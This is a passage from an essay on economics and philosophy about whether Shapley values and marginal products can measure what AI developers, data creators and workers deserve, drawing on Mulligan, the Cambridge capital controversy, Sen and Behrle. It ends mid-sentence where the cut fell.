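A royalty scheme can treat the Shapley value as a convenient formula the parties agree on, but the philosopher Thomas Mulligan uses it to measure what companies morally deserve. Mulligan (2026), in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, summarises his paper *What Do AI Companies Deserve?*, published in *AI & Ethics*. He argues that AI companies do not deserve all of their income, because they did not contribute all the important elements of their models. Much of the training data is public, and some of the algorithms came from elsewhere. He uses the Shapley value to separate what developers add, such as fine-tuning, from what other people or the public add. He concludes that the general point is robust and that the income companies deserve is "plausibly small". The paper also defends a tax on AI companies.

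The moral premise is that people deserve income in proportion to their economic contribution. Mulligan illustrates it with a community garden in The Inequality Podcast's *Thomas Mulligan Transcript* (2026). If Anne contributes twice as much as Beth to the harvest, she deserves twice as much of it. He denies that ownership alone counts as contributing. In his view, someone who inherits $10 million and earns half a million a year from bonds has contributed nothing themselves, although their money has contributed. His 2018 article *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?* (abstract on PhilArchive) applies the same premise to economic rent, which he defines as income that reflects no contribution, such as the extra pay of executives who control how their own salaries are set. The article examines six types of rent and concludes that nobody deserves them.

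The garden example is simpler than the case of an AI model because it takes for granted how much each gardener contributed. Suppose Anne could grow 20 baskets of vegetables alone and Beth 10, but together they grow 60. Dividing the baskets in proportion to what each could grow alone would give Anne 40 and Beth 20. The Shapley value divides the 30 extra baskets equally, which gives Anne 35 and Beth 25. Mulligan could be right to reply that the Shapley value is the correct measure of contribution and that Anne didn't contribute twice as much as Beth, but the principle of proportional reward doesn't establish this.

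How small a developer's share turns out to be depends on the values in the calculation. Take just two players, a developer and the public stock of text and published algorithms, which together produce a model worth 100. The developer's Shapley value is half of

100 + (what the developer could make alone) − (what the public stock would yield without the developer)

Some invented figures show the range:

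| Developer alone | Public stock without the developer | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 80 |
| 60 | 80 | 40 |

Mulligan's weaker conclusion holds in all four cases. The developer would get the full 100 only if the public stock added nothing, either alone or together with the developer, which isn't true of any large language model. The stronger conclusion, that the deserved income is small, requires values like those in the second row. The public stock would have to be worth a great deal without this developer, and the developer very little without the stock.

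A high figure in the middle column is defensible, because if one company had not trained a model on the public web, another probably would have. But someone has to do the training, so a value of 80 for the public stock includes the work of the other company's engineers, and it seems odd to credit the public with their labour. Setting the value at zero, as Wang and colleagues do for any coalition without the developer, avoids this problem but makes the developer look irreplaceable when it may have several close competitors. Neither figure is measured. Nick Vincent's proposal for an AI dividend would avoid having to estimate how much each company depends on data. AI companies would by default owe a tax for drawing on common resources, and a company could avoid the tax by tracing its models' capabilities to the data behind them.

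A company's income also differs from the value of what people make with its model. In the worked example, the developer's Shapley value is 23.3, so if the analyst paid OpenAI 20 to use ChatGPT, OpenAI would have received less than its share of the report's value, even before paying the newspaper. One could instead apply the calculation to the 20 alone and ask how much of it OpenAI would have earned without public data. Both calculations are sensible, but they can give opposite answers about whether the company is overpaid.

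In one respect, Mulligan's premises seem to support a stronger conclusion than the Shapley figures do. Part of a developer's share goes to its investors, some of whom will have inherited their money. By his reasoning about the bonds, the heirs among them don't deserve that income, even if the company's contribution was large.

Not everyone will accept the premise. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Mulligan's 2017 book *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, Mulligan underestimates how much people disagree about justice. Rewarding merit has wide appeal in simple settings, such as experiments in which two people divide a sum of money, but extending it to a whole society means taking sides on controversial questions. Dividing an AI company's income is much closer to the whole-society case. People who agree about Anne and Beth might still disagree about whether the company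 owes anything to a scientist who published an algorithm for free and never expected payment.

### Whether the axioms show that the shares are fair

Wang and colleagues call the Shapley value a fair metric of each party's contribution and cite the axioms in support. An obvious objection is that Shapley's theorem proves only that anyone who accepts the four axioms must accept the Shapley value. It gives no reason to accept the axioms themselves. If "fair" simply means "satisfies the axioms", the Shapley value is fair by definition, and calling it fair doesn't help a newspaper unhappy with its 23.3 decide whether its complaint is justified.

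Other rules satisfy most of the same conditions. One gives each player what it could make alone and divides the remainder equally, so in the worked example W receives 60 and M and D receive 20 each. This rule is efficient, symmetric and additive, but it violates the null player condition because a fourth player with a useless archive would receive 15. Most people would find that hard to defend between rival companies, but members of a cooperative might think it right to support a colleague whose project came to nothing. A rule that dropped symmetry could divide the pieces according to cost, effort or need.

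Researchers who use the Shapley value sometimes reject its results. *AME* describes a free-riding problem in which weak contributors earn undeserved credit from small coalitions. Suppose an analyst with a working model could gain 60 from Le Monde's archive or 20 from a local newsletter, but only 60 from both, because Le Monde has already covered everything in the newsletter. The Shapley value gives Le Monde 50 and the newsletter 10, although the finished report would be no worse without the newsletter. *AME* responds with a penalty that reduces the credit from small coalitions. It is debatable whether this is an improvement, since the newsletter would have been useful if Le Monde had refused to license its archive. The axioms can't settle this, because the penalty's supporters dispute the result the axioms produce.

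Defenders can answer that the Shapley value doesn't depend on one particular list of axioms. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that a single requirement can replace both additivity and the null player condition. It says that if none of a player's marginal contributions falls, the player's share must not fall. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again leaves only the Shapley value. It is more natural to want this from a system of pay than additivity, and a rule that broke it could pay a newspaper less after the newspaper improved its archive.

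In 1980, Roger Myerson derived the Shapley value another way. Besides efficiency, he required that any two players lose the same amount if the other leaves. In the worked example, if the developer left, the analyst would lose 13.3, falling from 53.3 to 40. If the analyst left, the developer and the newspaper would divide the value of their digest equally, and the developer would also lose 13.3, falling from 23.3 to 10. If either the developer or the newspaper left, the other would lose 23.3. Only the Shapley value meets both requirements for the full group and for every smaller group that might remain.

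These results make it hard to dismiss the Shapley value as a product of one convenient technical assumption. Defenders can also fairly point out that every method of dividing money rests on some principle, which a negotiated licence fee usually leaves unstated. With axioms, the newspaper can at least identify which condition it disputes. But the only information all three proofs use about the players is the value function, which records what each coalition could produce. It does not record how hard the journalists worked, what OpenAI promised them, or whether OpenAI had permission to use their articles. Someone who thinks those facts should affect payment can accept the proofs and still reject the shares.

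## What the dispute over measuring capital shows

The firm that sold housing reports used 100 units of labour and 100 units of computing. An hour is a reasonable unit of labour, at least among analysts of similar skill, but a unit of computing is harder to define. The firm might own chips, a building to house them and a trained model, and no physical scale makes a building equal to a given number of chips. The obvious solution is to add up their prices in euros. From the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s, economists argued over whether measuring capital this way undermines the claim that it earns its marginal product.

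*Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) traces the dispute to an article that Joan Robinson of the University of Cambridge published in 1953–54. Robinson complained that teachers had students write output as a function of labour and capital (K), then hurried them on before they could ask "in what units K is measured". Piero Sraffa and Luigi Pasinetti, also at Cambridge, took her side. Their main opponents were Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow at MIT, in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

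### Adding up unlike machines

Adding up prices is a problem because the price of a machine depends on the rate of profit, the return investors get on money they put into production. (The participants often called it the rate of interest, and the difference doesn't matter here.) A buyer pays for the machine's future earnings, and a euro earned next year is worth less today when money can earn a higher return elsewhere.

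Suppose a batch of chips will earn €110 in one year and then be worthless, while a building will earn €11 a year indefinitely. At a 10% interest rate, the chips are worth €100 and the building €110, a total of €210. At 5%, the chips are worth about €105 and the building €220, a total of about €325. The firm's measured capital is about half as large again, although it owns the same things. Measuring everything in chips instead of euros doesn't help, because the building is worth 1.1 batches of chips at 10% and 2.1 batches at 5%. Valuing each item at its cost of production doesn't help either, because production takes time, so the cost includes interest on money spent along the way.

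Clark's theory runs in the opposite direction, deriving capital's marginal product from the quantity of capital, and the rate of profit from that marginal product. If economists need the rate of profit to calculate the quantity of capital, they have assumed what they set out to explain. Sraffa asked what good such a quantity was if it depended on the rate of interest and so couldn't be used to determine that rate.

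The problem disappears in an economy with only one good. A farm that grows wheat from wheat can measure both its output and its capital in tonnes, without using prices. Samuelson drew three "parables" from economies like this: the marginal product of capital determines the rate of interest, more capital means a lower rate, and the relative scarcity of labour and capital explains how income is divided between workers and owners.

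Solow immediately accepted that different machines could be treated as a single quantity only "in very special cases", but he thought the one-good model was close enough to the truth to be useful with real data. Others tried to make these cases seem less restrictive. In 1956, Trevor Swan imagined capital as a Meccano set that people could rebuild into any machine at no cost. Samuelson's 1962 model appeared to have many kinds of machine, but he assumed every industry combined labour and capital in the same proportions. Relative prices therefore did not change with the rate of profit, so the model really had only one good.

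The exact conditions are very strict. Franklin Fisher considered firms that make interchangeable products, each firm with its own capital. Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, restate his 1965 result that the firms' capital can be combined into one quantity only if they all have the same production function, apart from differences in how efficient their capital is.

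### Two ways to make champagne

The best-known example in the dispute comes from Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*. Cohen and Harcourt present it as two techniques for making champagne from free grapes, using only labour and time:

- *Technique A* uses 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. The labour produces brandy, which then ferments into champagne.
- *Technique B* uses 2 units of labour three periods before, to make grape juice that ripens into wine, and 6 units one period before, to shake the wine.

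A producer who pays wages early must wait for the return, so each wage bill grows at the rate of interest *r* until the champagne is sold. Measured in wages for one unit of labour, the costs are

A: 7(1 + *r*)²

B: 2(1 + *r*)³ + 6(1 + *r*)

| Interest rate per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 25% | 10.94 | 11.41 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
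| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

At low rates, A is cheaper because it needs 7 units of labour instead of 8. As the rate rises, B becomes cheaper because most of its labour comes late and accumulates little interest. At very high rates, the interest on B's 2 early units grows so large that A is cheaper again. Economists call this return to an earlier technique *reswitching*. A period can be any length, so these rates are less extreme than they may look. If a period lasts ten years, the two switches happen at about 4.1% and 7.2% a year.

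Reswitching contradicts a rule that most economists had taken for granted. When the rate of profit falls, tying up money becomes cheaper, so firms should move to methods that use more capital per worker. If the rate falls from 120% to 75%, producers move from A to B, so by this rule B must be the more capital-intensive technique. If the rate then falls to 20%, they move back to A, so A must be more capital-intensive. The rule therefore fails at one of the switches, however one ranks the techniques.

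Putting a value on the unfinished champagne shows where it fails. Suppose a producer finishes one bottle every period and the rate is 100%. Under A, just after paying wages, the producer has one new bottle that has cost 7 and one a period old that has cost 14 with interest. That makes 21 for 7 units of labour, or 3 per unit. Under B, the producer has three unfinished bottles that have cost 2, 4 and 14 with interest, which makes 20 for 8 units of labour, or 2.5 per unit. When the rate drops just below 100%, producers therefore move from A to B, the technique with less capital per worker. When it drops just below 50%, they move back to A, and capital per worker rises as expected, from about 1.9 to 2.5.

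The example also makes it hard to infer each side's contribution from the method of production. Producers use technique A at both 20% and 120%, with the same labour and the same wait, but wages make up 69% of the price of a bottle at 20% and only 21% at 120%. Something besides the technique has to explain the difference, such as savers' impatience or workers' bargaining power.

Samuelson conceded that the traditional account "cannot be universally valid". But he also suspected that a modern economy has so many techniques to choose from that it usually shows diminishing returns anyway, as Mises Daily's *The Reswitching Question* points out. Joseph Stiglitz dismissed reswitching as unimportant in practice. C. E. Ferguson said in 1969 that he had faith in the aggregate theory, but admitted that relying on it was a matter of faith until statisticians settled the question.

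Having more techniques helps less than Samuelson hoped. Baqaee and Farhi write that exact reswitching cannot happen when producers can vary their methods smoothly. But when they smoothed the champagne example by letting the two techniques make slightly different goods that consumers could substitute for each other, the value of capital per worker still rose with the interest rate over some ranges and fell over others.

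### The general-equilibrium reply

Defenders of marginal products could also do without a total quantity of capital. Christopher Bliss and Frank Hahn turned to general-equilibrium models, which list every kind of machine separately and solve for all prices and quantities at once. In such a model, each kind of chip has its own marginal product, and its rent equals that marginal product under competition. Nobody has to decide how many chips a building is worth. The model also avoids circular reasoning because it solves for the rate of profit along with the prices, and unknowns in simultaneous equations can depend on each other.

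According to Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow’s “Three Denials”*, Fisher therefore held that the dispute concerned the foundations of macroeconomics and did not affect the marginal-product theory of distribution. This seems right for a single firm. The housing-report firm can take the price of a chip as given and work out whether another chip would pay for itself, without knowing the total capital of France.

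This reply leaves most of what Clark wanted to explain unexplained. He had claimed that interest falls as capital grows, other things being equal. Bliss himself concluded in 1975 that general-equilibrium theory doesn't support the idea that an input will be cheaper where there is more of it. Hahn wrote that the theory "is not committed to a relative scarcity theory of distribution". Rents still equal marginal products, but the equality no longer shows that owners receive a high return because capital is scarce. Pasinetti added that reswitching can happen however finely a model divides machines, and doesn't come from adding them together. The champagne example supports him, since its costs contain only dated amounts of labour and an interest rate.

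Robinson thought her objection to the use of equilibrium mattered more than reswitching. Comparing two economies already in equilibrium, one with more capital than the other, doesn't show what happens while an economy accumulates capital, and that process may change where the economy ends up. Later work in general-equilibrium theory found no general reason to expect an economy to reach equilibrium at all. This matters for AI because rents need to equal marginal products only in equilibrium, and a market in which developers are still competing for scarce chips plainly hasn't reached it.

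None of this shows that capital contributes nothing or that its owners deserve nothing. Robinson believed that profit came from the legal and economic power that ownership gives. An Austrian-school article in Mises Daily explains interest by people's preference for having things sooner, and argues that this explanation holds even when reswitching occurs. Both views are compatible with Samuelson's arithmetic, which refutes one explanation of profit but doesn't establish another.

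### Why a good statistical fit proves little

Cohen and Harcourt think the English side won the theoretical argument about aggregate production functions. Most macroeconomists kept using these functions anyway. Baqaee and Farhi attribute this partly to the critics' failure to offer a workable alternative when economists had little detailed data or computing power. Their method starts with as many separate inputs as the technology requires and derives the behaviour of the whole economy from them. They would treat labour the same way, since adding up different skills is difficult in the same way as adding up different machines.

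Aggregate functions also fit the data well. When Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas estimated one for the American economy in 1928, they found exponents of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, close to the shares of income that each received. This looks like evidence that the market pays each input its marginal product. Felipe and McCombie argue that an accounting identity undermines it. By definition,

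value of output = wages + profits

Suppose wages are always 60% of the value of output. If the wage rate and the rate of profit stay the same, 1% more labour goes with a 0.6% rise in that value, and 1% more capital goes with a 0.4% rise. Someone who fits a production function to these figures will tend to find exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, whether the 60% came from marginal products, union bargaining or a law. In Fisher's 1971 simulations, a Cobb–Douglas function fitted well as long as the income shares stayed constant, even when the underlying technology was inconsistent with any aggregate function.

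The housing-report firm's exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 were assumed, so its marginal products determined its payments. But an economist who estimates the exponents from a country's wages and profits cannot use them to show that those wages and profits match what each side contributed.

### AI capital in the national accounts

"AI capital" is a particularly mixed category, which Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues define in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026) as a combination of software, data and computing power. Separating it from other capital, as Luduvice and Pinheiro also do, improves on a single total. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) goes further and treats computing power as equipment that firms cannot convert to other uses and that earns its own rent. In that model, adding more of this equipment while it is very scarce lowers wages and raises the rent on traditional capital.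 Past a certain threshold, adding more raises both wages and that rent, a difference that a single figure for capital would hide.

Official statisticians have to put a money value on these assets. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies, lists AI as a distinct type of software and counts data as an asset. According to *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025), the recommended value of data is the cost of producing them, including labour, purchased inputs and wear on equipment. For companies that sell in a market, statisticians add a mark-up for the expected profit from the data. Coyle and Poquiz call the result circular, because the value of the training data changes with the value of the AI services the data help to produce.

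Their concern is accurate statistics, and the connection with fair shares is an inference, though it seems a natural one. Suppose a developer spends €80 million assembling a dataset and expects it to be very profitable, so statisticians add a mark-up and record it at €100 million. A court then orders the developer to pay the writers a royalty on future sales. The expected profit disappears and the recorded value drops to €80 million, although the articles are the same and the model works as well as before. Anyone who had used the €100 million figure to show how much the developer's data contributed would have been assuming that the writers would go unpaid.

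The annual cost of using AI equipment raises a similar problem. The standard formula, which Bontadini and colleagues apply to AI producers, is

annual cost = price × (required rate of return + depreciation − expected growth in price)

Suppose a server costs €100,000, depreciates by 25% a year and is expected to fall in price by another 15%. Its annual cost is €50,000 if the owner requires a 10% return and €60,000 if the owner requires 20%. An economist who measures the server's contribution by this cost will find that it contributes a fifth more in the second case, even though it does the same calculations. Because the measurement assumes the required return, it can't show that the return is justified.

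Capital's measured share also depends on whether a firm owns its AI system or pays to use someone else's. If the housing-report firm owns the system, the income from it counts as the firm's capital income. If the firm pays €20 for the same service through the cloud, the accounts record the payment as a purchase, like electricity, and as revenue for the provider. Bontadini and colleagues conclude that cloud services make capital's share look too small in the industries that use AI and too large in the industry that produces it. For the economy as a whole, the two errors roughly cancel unless providers are earning extra profits from market power. The 2025 standard treats some long-term contracts for dedicated equipment as investment by the user, but not ordinary pay-per-use access to a model.

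Even the quantity of AI that a firm buys depends on how it is measured. Bontadini and colleagues estimated price trends from 19 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. The price per token fell by about 24.5% a year. Adjusted for capability, using a score that combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, it fell by about 38.5% a year. Both rates are uncertain because there were so few releases. At these rates, if a firm's spending stayed the same for three years, its AI input would have grown 2.3-fold by the first measure and 4.3-fold by the second. This problem of judging quality is separate from Robinson's circularity. An analyst who only wants documents summarised might prefer the lower figure.

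Some contributions barely appear in the accounts. Coyle and Poquiz note that in May 2025, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so most users were getting a service with no recorded price. Official statisticians also don't count most of the work of reorganising a firm around AI as investment, although Bontadini and colleagues think AI is much less productive without that work. When AI helps an airline plan better routes, the fuel savings usually show up in total factor productivity, the part of growth that statisticians cannot assign to any input.

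These figures are still useful for tracking investment or comparing industries. Coyle and Poquiz also suggest experiments that vary the training data and measure how the model's performance changes. Such experiments would avoid assuming a profit at the start, and they resemble the comparisons between coalitions that a Shapley calculation needs.

### What carries over to the Shapley value

Robinson and Samuelson were arguing about marginal products, so applying their dispute to the Shapley value is an inference. Robinson's question about units has little force against the basic Shapley value, because a player doesn't need a size. Chips, models and archives can all be separate players, however different they are, and nobody has to know whether OpenAI amounts to a hundred units of capital or a million.

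The Aumann–Shapley version is more vulnerable to Robinson's problem because it averages marginal products over different scales of production, which requires a quantity of computing, *K*. The problem doesn't arise if *K* counts identical chips. But if *K* is the total value in euros of chips, buildings and models, it changes with the rate of profit. Listing each kind of equipment separately would avoid this, but would require a far more detailed production function.

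Both versions can also take in the rate of profit through the value function. In the worked example, the analyst's own report was worth 40, the automatic digest 20 and the full report 100. Suppose the analyst's own report is ready at once, but the other two take two years because OpenAI must first train a model on the archive. The full report will then sell for 144 and the digest for 28.8. At an interest rate of 20% a year, these are worth 100 and 20 today, so the shares are the same as before. At other rates they change:

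| Interest rate per year | Full report's value today | Analyst's share | OpenAI's and Le Monde's share, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 130.6 | 47.1% | 26.5% |
| 20% | 100 | 53.3% | 23.3% |
| 50% | 64 | 68.3% | 15.8% |

A higher rate favours the analyst, whose report involves no wait. The three of them can reasonably treat the rate as given, since one contract won't affect it. Using such shares to show that investors in general earn what their capital contributes would be harder to justify, because the calculation already includes the return to investors.

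Wages enter the calculation in the same way. The analyst's unaided report is worth 40 only because clients would otherwise have to pay another analyst about that much. If AI reduces what analysts can charge, and the unaided report falls to 20 while the full report still sells for 100, the analyst's Shapley value falls from 53.3 to 40. The values for OpenAI and Le Monde rise from 23.3 to 30 each. The analyst works just as well as before, but a general fall in analysts' pay has lowered this analyst's measured contribution. An argument that analysts should accept lower pay because their Shapley values have fallen would therefore be partly circular.

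A value function that doesn't use money avoids these effects. Wang and colleagues, for instance, score painters with likelihoods, which contain no wages or interest rates, so the painters would split a royalty in the same proportions at any rate of profit. The size of the royalty would still depend on what users pay for pictures.

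## The objection that joint contributions cannot be separated

Amartya Sen argued in 1982 that even if economists could measure every input exactly and every market were perfectly competitive, marginal products would not show who had produced what. He was reviewing a book by Peter Bauer, a development economist at the London School of Economics, who held that prosperous people and the resources they own normally produce the incomes those people receive. Sen called this the personal production view. It makes sense for someone who lives alone and eats what they grow, but almost all production is joint.

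Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014) reprints the core of Sen's argument that the personal production view "confounds the marginal impact with total contribution". Marginal products help people decide where to put additional resources, but they don't divide up what existing resources have made. Paying the housing-report firm's analysts their marginal product gives them €60 of its €100, but that doesn't mean they made €60 of the output and the computers made the rest. The firm would produce nothing if it lacked either analysts or computers.

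Prices cause a further difficulty. Sen doubted that an Indian barber or circus performer produces less than a British one, but the Indian earns far less. Measuring production by earnings means counting two equally good haircuts as unequal products.

Bauer replied in The New York Review of Books that June. He denied having said that people in an open society get their just deserts. He claimed that they normally earn their incomes instead of extracting them from others, and that it isn't obviously unjust for people who produce more to receive more. He wrote that nobody takes income from the Indian barber, and he had explicitly excepted monopoly incomes. He also complained that Sen never said how he himself would judge a distribution of income or handle joint production.

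Sen answered that Bauer had still not explained how to identify what each person produced. He added that joint production is a central moral problem only for someone who ties reward to production. A utilitarian, who judges a distribution by its effect on well-being, can decide what to pay people without working out who made what.

Bauer's weaker claim holds up against this objection better than Sen allows. OpenAI and Le Monde can reach an agreement in which neither extracts anything from the other, even if nobody can say which of them produced the value. But the weaker claim doesn't support the conclusion that either company's income matches its contribution.

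### Differences without separate products

Sen returned to the argument in *The Moral Standing of the Market* (1985). Behrle thinks Sen was right that joint output can't be divided into each person's separate product, but that he concluded too much from this. Suppose a workshop makes ten chairs a day with a certain worker and nine without. This doesn't mean the worker built one of the chairs, since everyone may have worked on all ten. But the worker still increased output by one chair, and that increase can measure the worker's importance as a partial cause of the output.

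This draws on a measure of causal strength that Northcott (2005) defends in *Comparing apples with oranges*. The strength of a cause is how much of the effect it is responsible for, which we find by comparing what happens with and without it. Causes can be compared this way even if they have no common unit. In one of his examples, a man calls his dog just as a gust of wind blows it towards him. The call works through the dog's brain, while the wind physically pushes the dog. But if the dog would have moved three metres less without the call and one metre less without the wind, the call was the stronger cause.

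Northcott explains a limit of the measure with an example from the biologist Richard Lewontin. One man mixes mortar and another lays bricks, and it would be absurd to compare their contributions to the wall by volume. Northcott argues that the comparison fails because neither man could have made any wall alone, not because bricks differ from mortar. Each is therefore responsible for the whole wall, and the measure can never rank one above the other. In his terms, causes have separable effects only if at least one of them could have produced some of the effect by itself. Two lightning bolts are the same kind of cause, but if a chemical reaction needs the energy of both, the larger bolt gets no more credit than the smaller.

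In the worked example, the analyst could write a report alone, so the analyst's effect can be separated from the others'. Neither the developer nor the newspaper could produce anything alone, so on Northcott's account the equal losses from removing either one do not indicate which mattered more. The losses would be equal even if one had done a day's work and the other a century's. Sen's objection therefore still largely applies to the developer and the newspaper, whose shares are most in dispute.

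Northcott does allow informative comparisons between versions of a cause. Nobody can speak without a brain or without vocal cords, but a severe stroke may reduce someone's speech far more than a sore throat does. Similarly, one could ask how much worse the analyst's report would be if Le Monde had never covered housing, or if OpenAI had supplied its previous model. The answers would help the analyst decide which improvement to pay for, but they wouldn't divide the 100.

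Some philosophers reject the idea of measuring causal contribution. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, use their own article as an example. Suppose author A had the guiding idea but did almost no work, B put in most of the hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and C wrote most of the words. A comes first if the test is whether the paper would have existed without that person. B may come first if the test is how close a person's input came to being enough to produce the paper. C comes first on a word count. Baron, Beebee and colleagues see no sensible way to choose one of these as *the* degree of causation, and recommend using the particular facts directly. For example, the co-authors might owe A the most gratitude for the idea and still think A should do the rewriting.

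Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that a measure can be useful without being the only one. In psychology experiments, people's ratings of causes follow stable patterns. For example, when a cooking team needs only one high score to win, people rate each of three high scorers as less of a cause than a lone high scorer. But Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. So even if the analyst, OpenAI and Le Monde agreed on how to measure their causal importance, they would need a further argument to show what each deserves.

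### The Contribution Principle and its defenders

The usual link between contribution and reward is the *Contribution Principle*, which holds that workers deserve economic reward in proportion to their productive contribution. Its leading philosophical defenders are Mulligan, who applied it to AI companies, and David Miller, in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999). Mulligan cites social psychology experiments as evidence that nearly everyone thinks people deserve to get out of an enterprise in proportion to what they put in.

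In Behrle's reconstruction, the rest of the defence is that the point of an economy is, roughly, to benefit the people who take part in it, so a worker's contribution is the benefit their labour brings to others. The market value of the extra output approximates that benefit. The approximation is imperfect because rich customers can outbid poor ones for something both want equally, and because two reports may each sell for €100 although one client would have paid €500. Defenders can accept corrections for these flaws without giving up the principle.

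One can also accept the principle without accepting existing markets as they are. Miller and Mulligan both require a degree of equal opportunity. Since the principle concerns what workers deserve for their labour, a market socialist could accept it while rejecting private income from capital. In that form, it might justify high pay for an AI engineer without justifying any return to the company's shareholders.

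Olsaretti (2009), in *Productive contributions and deserved market rewards*, breaks the argument for market incomes into three premises: contribution is a plausible basis for desert, a distribution based on contribution is just, and free markets reward people according to contribution. She regards Miller's version of the argument as the most sophisticated. She finds the first premise less evident than most people suppose, though she doesn't reject it, and she gives reasons to doubt the third. Her main reservations are about the second. That seems the right premise to question, because a journalist might deserve something for an article while something else, such as need or a contract, matters more in deciding who should get the money. Napoletano (2024), in *Desert or dignity?*, goes further and challenges the idea that anyone can deserve wages at all.

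### The house that multiplies wheat

In *Desert and Economic Interdependence* (The Journal of Philosophy, 2025), Behrle grants nearly everything the defenders claim. He relies on the requirement that a basis for desert be about the person. Mulligan himself accepts this requirement as a matter of degree and calls it the Aboutness Principle.

In his central case, a fable, a hundred workers build a house of mud and thatch that multiplies whatever they put inside it by 100. Each brings some of the material, but they would still have built the house without any one person's share. They then fill it with wheat they grew separately. Ninety-nine of them bring one bushel each, and the last brings ten. The house turns their 109 bushels into 10,900.

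Without the last worker, the group would have 1,000 fewer bushels, and without any one of the others it would have 100 fewer. Payment by marginal product pays each worker that amount. The payments add up to exactly 10,900, so the arithmetic looks right, but nobody is paid for building the house. The house would still stand without any one of its builders, so building it adds nothing to anyone's marginal product, even though all but 109 of the bushels depend on it.

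Behrle says that people do something *only together* when they make a greater difference as a group than the sum of their individual differences. Ordinary interdependence doesn't have this effect. In another of his examples, one fertiliser makes a plant grow 2 inches taller and a second makes it grow 4 inches taller, but both together add 14. Their marginal products are 10 and 12, which are proportionally much closer than 2 and 4, because each includes the extra 8 inches gained by combining them. In the fable, no individual gets credit for the combination, so the pay has the same ten-to-one ratio as the wheat.

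A defender could answer that ten to one is fair after all, because the house multiplies everyone's wheat equally and so cancels out. Behrle replies that the last worker's 1,000 bushels depend on both her labour and the house. Without her labour there would be none, and without the house there would be 10. Her labour therefore accounts for 1,000 bushels and the house for 990, so about half the credit belongs to the builders. If each worker kept half of their marginal product and all 100 shared the other half equally, she would receive about 555 bushels and the others about 105 each, a ratio of about 5.3 to one.

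Behrle argues that real economies work like the house. A television is worthless as a television without electricity, shipping, a way to take payment and people who make programmes. Almost any worker's labour would lose all its value if any one of many separate groups stopped working. If a bank analyst's marginal product is *a* and ten such groups exist, each group also makes a difference of *a* to the value of the analyst's work. The analyst's own importance is then *a*, compared with the groups' combined 10*a*.

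Ten is only an illustration, and the number depends on how one draws the groups. Counting lorry drivers and power workers as one group would lower it without changing anything in the economy. Behrle needs only the claim that others matter more than the analyst does, which holds for most groupings, but the method can't produce a definite percentage.

A highly paid worker might answer that others also depend on them, since an exceptional engineer makes thousands of other people more productive. Behrle first responds with the textbook argument that each additional worker leaves less equipment for the others, so one person's presence usually has no effect on the average productivity of the rest, or slightly lowers it. He doesn't want to rely too heavily on that argument, and his example of road maintenance is more persuasive. If every maintenance worker stopped, the economy would stop functioning,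 but the losses that each worker individually prevents add up to far less than that. Behrle calls the productivity left over after counting individual effects "manna from heaven", and nobody can object to sharing it equally on the basis of their own contribution.

He considers exceptional entrepreneurs separately, arguing that even if one person enormously raised everyone else's productivity, that effect would itself depend on groups of other workers. This reply is weaker than the rest of the argument if it has to show that entrepreneurs deserve no more than others, but it does show that they can't claim the whole effect as their own.

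### Whether averaging restores the group's credit

The Shapley value seems well suited to this problem, because it looks at coalitions in which the house hasn't yet gone up. Behrle's story doesn't specify how many workers the house requires, only that 99 are enough. Suppose it needs some minimum number, and that any smaller group simply keeps its own wheat. As the workers arrive in random order, whoever brings the group up to the minimum gets credit for multiplying all the wheat collected so far. Averaging over every order gives these results:

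| Builders needed | Last worker, in bushels | Each other worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 920 | 101 | 9.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 563 | 104 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 99 | 127 | 109 | 1.2 to 1 |

Marginal products are 1,000 and 100 in all three cases. The Shapley value therefore reflects what the builders do together, and when 50 builders are needed, it comes very close to the division implied by Behrle's own reasoning.

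But averaging doesn't always help the larger group. Behrle quotes an example from Mulligan in which a capitalist's tools produce nothing alone, $10 with one worker and $17 with two. A competitive employer would pay each worker their marginal product of $7 and keep $3. The Shapley value gives the capitalist $9 and each worker $4, because the tools are irreplaceable and the workers can substitute for each other.

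Behrle objects to using the Shapley value to defend unequal pay because it is impossible to calculate for a whole economy and, more fundamentally, because many of the coalitions it considers make no sense for specialised work. Nobody can say what a bank analyst would add as the first person in the economy, or the thousandth, because the job would not exist. Asking what the same person would add as a farmer doesn't help, since the question is what the analyst's work is worth.

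The first objection is decisive for an economy but not for a single report with three contributors. The second can be answered by assigning values in which the analyst's work adds nothing to a coalition too small to support the analyst's job, just as OpenAI's model adds nothing before any training data arrives. But this answer does little to help defenders of high pay, because specialists would earn no credit in any order where they arrived before the people their work depends on, and their average credit would often fall well below their marginal product.

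Averaging doesn't answer a deeper part of Behrle's argument. When 50 builders are needed, the last worker's 563 bushels still depend on the other 99 workers, so that figure doesn't measure her contribution alone either. The Shapley value restores the missing collective work to the total, but each share still depends on more than one person.

### Writers who are individually negligible

Behrle discusses workers, not training data, so applying his argument to data creators is an inference. The argument fits them closely in one respect, because data creators can make most of their difference only together. Suppose the housing-report firm's archive contains a million articles, each by a different writer, and output is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.2, with other inputs fixed. Removing one article lowers output by about 0.00002%. A million such losses add up to 20%, but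 removing the whole archive stops production entirely.

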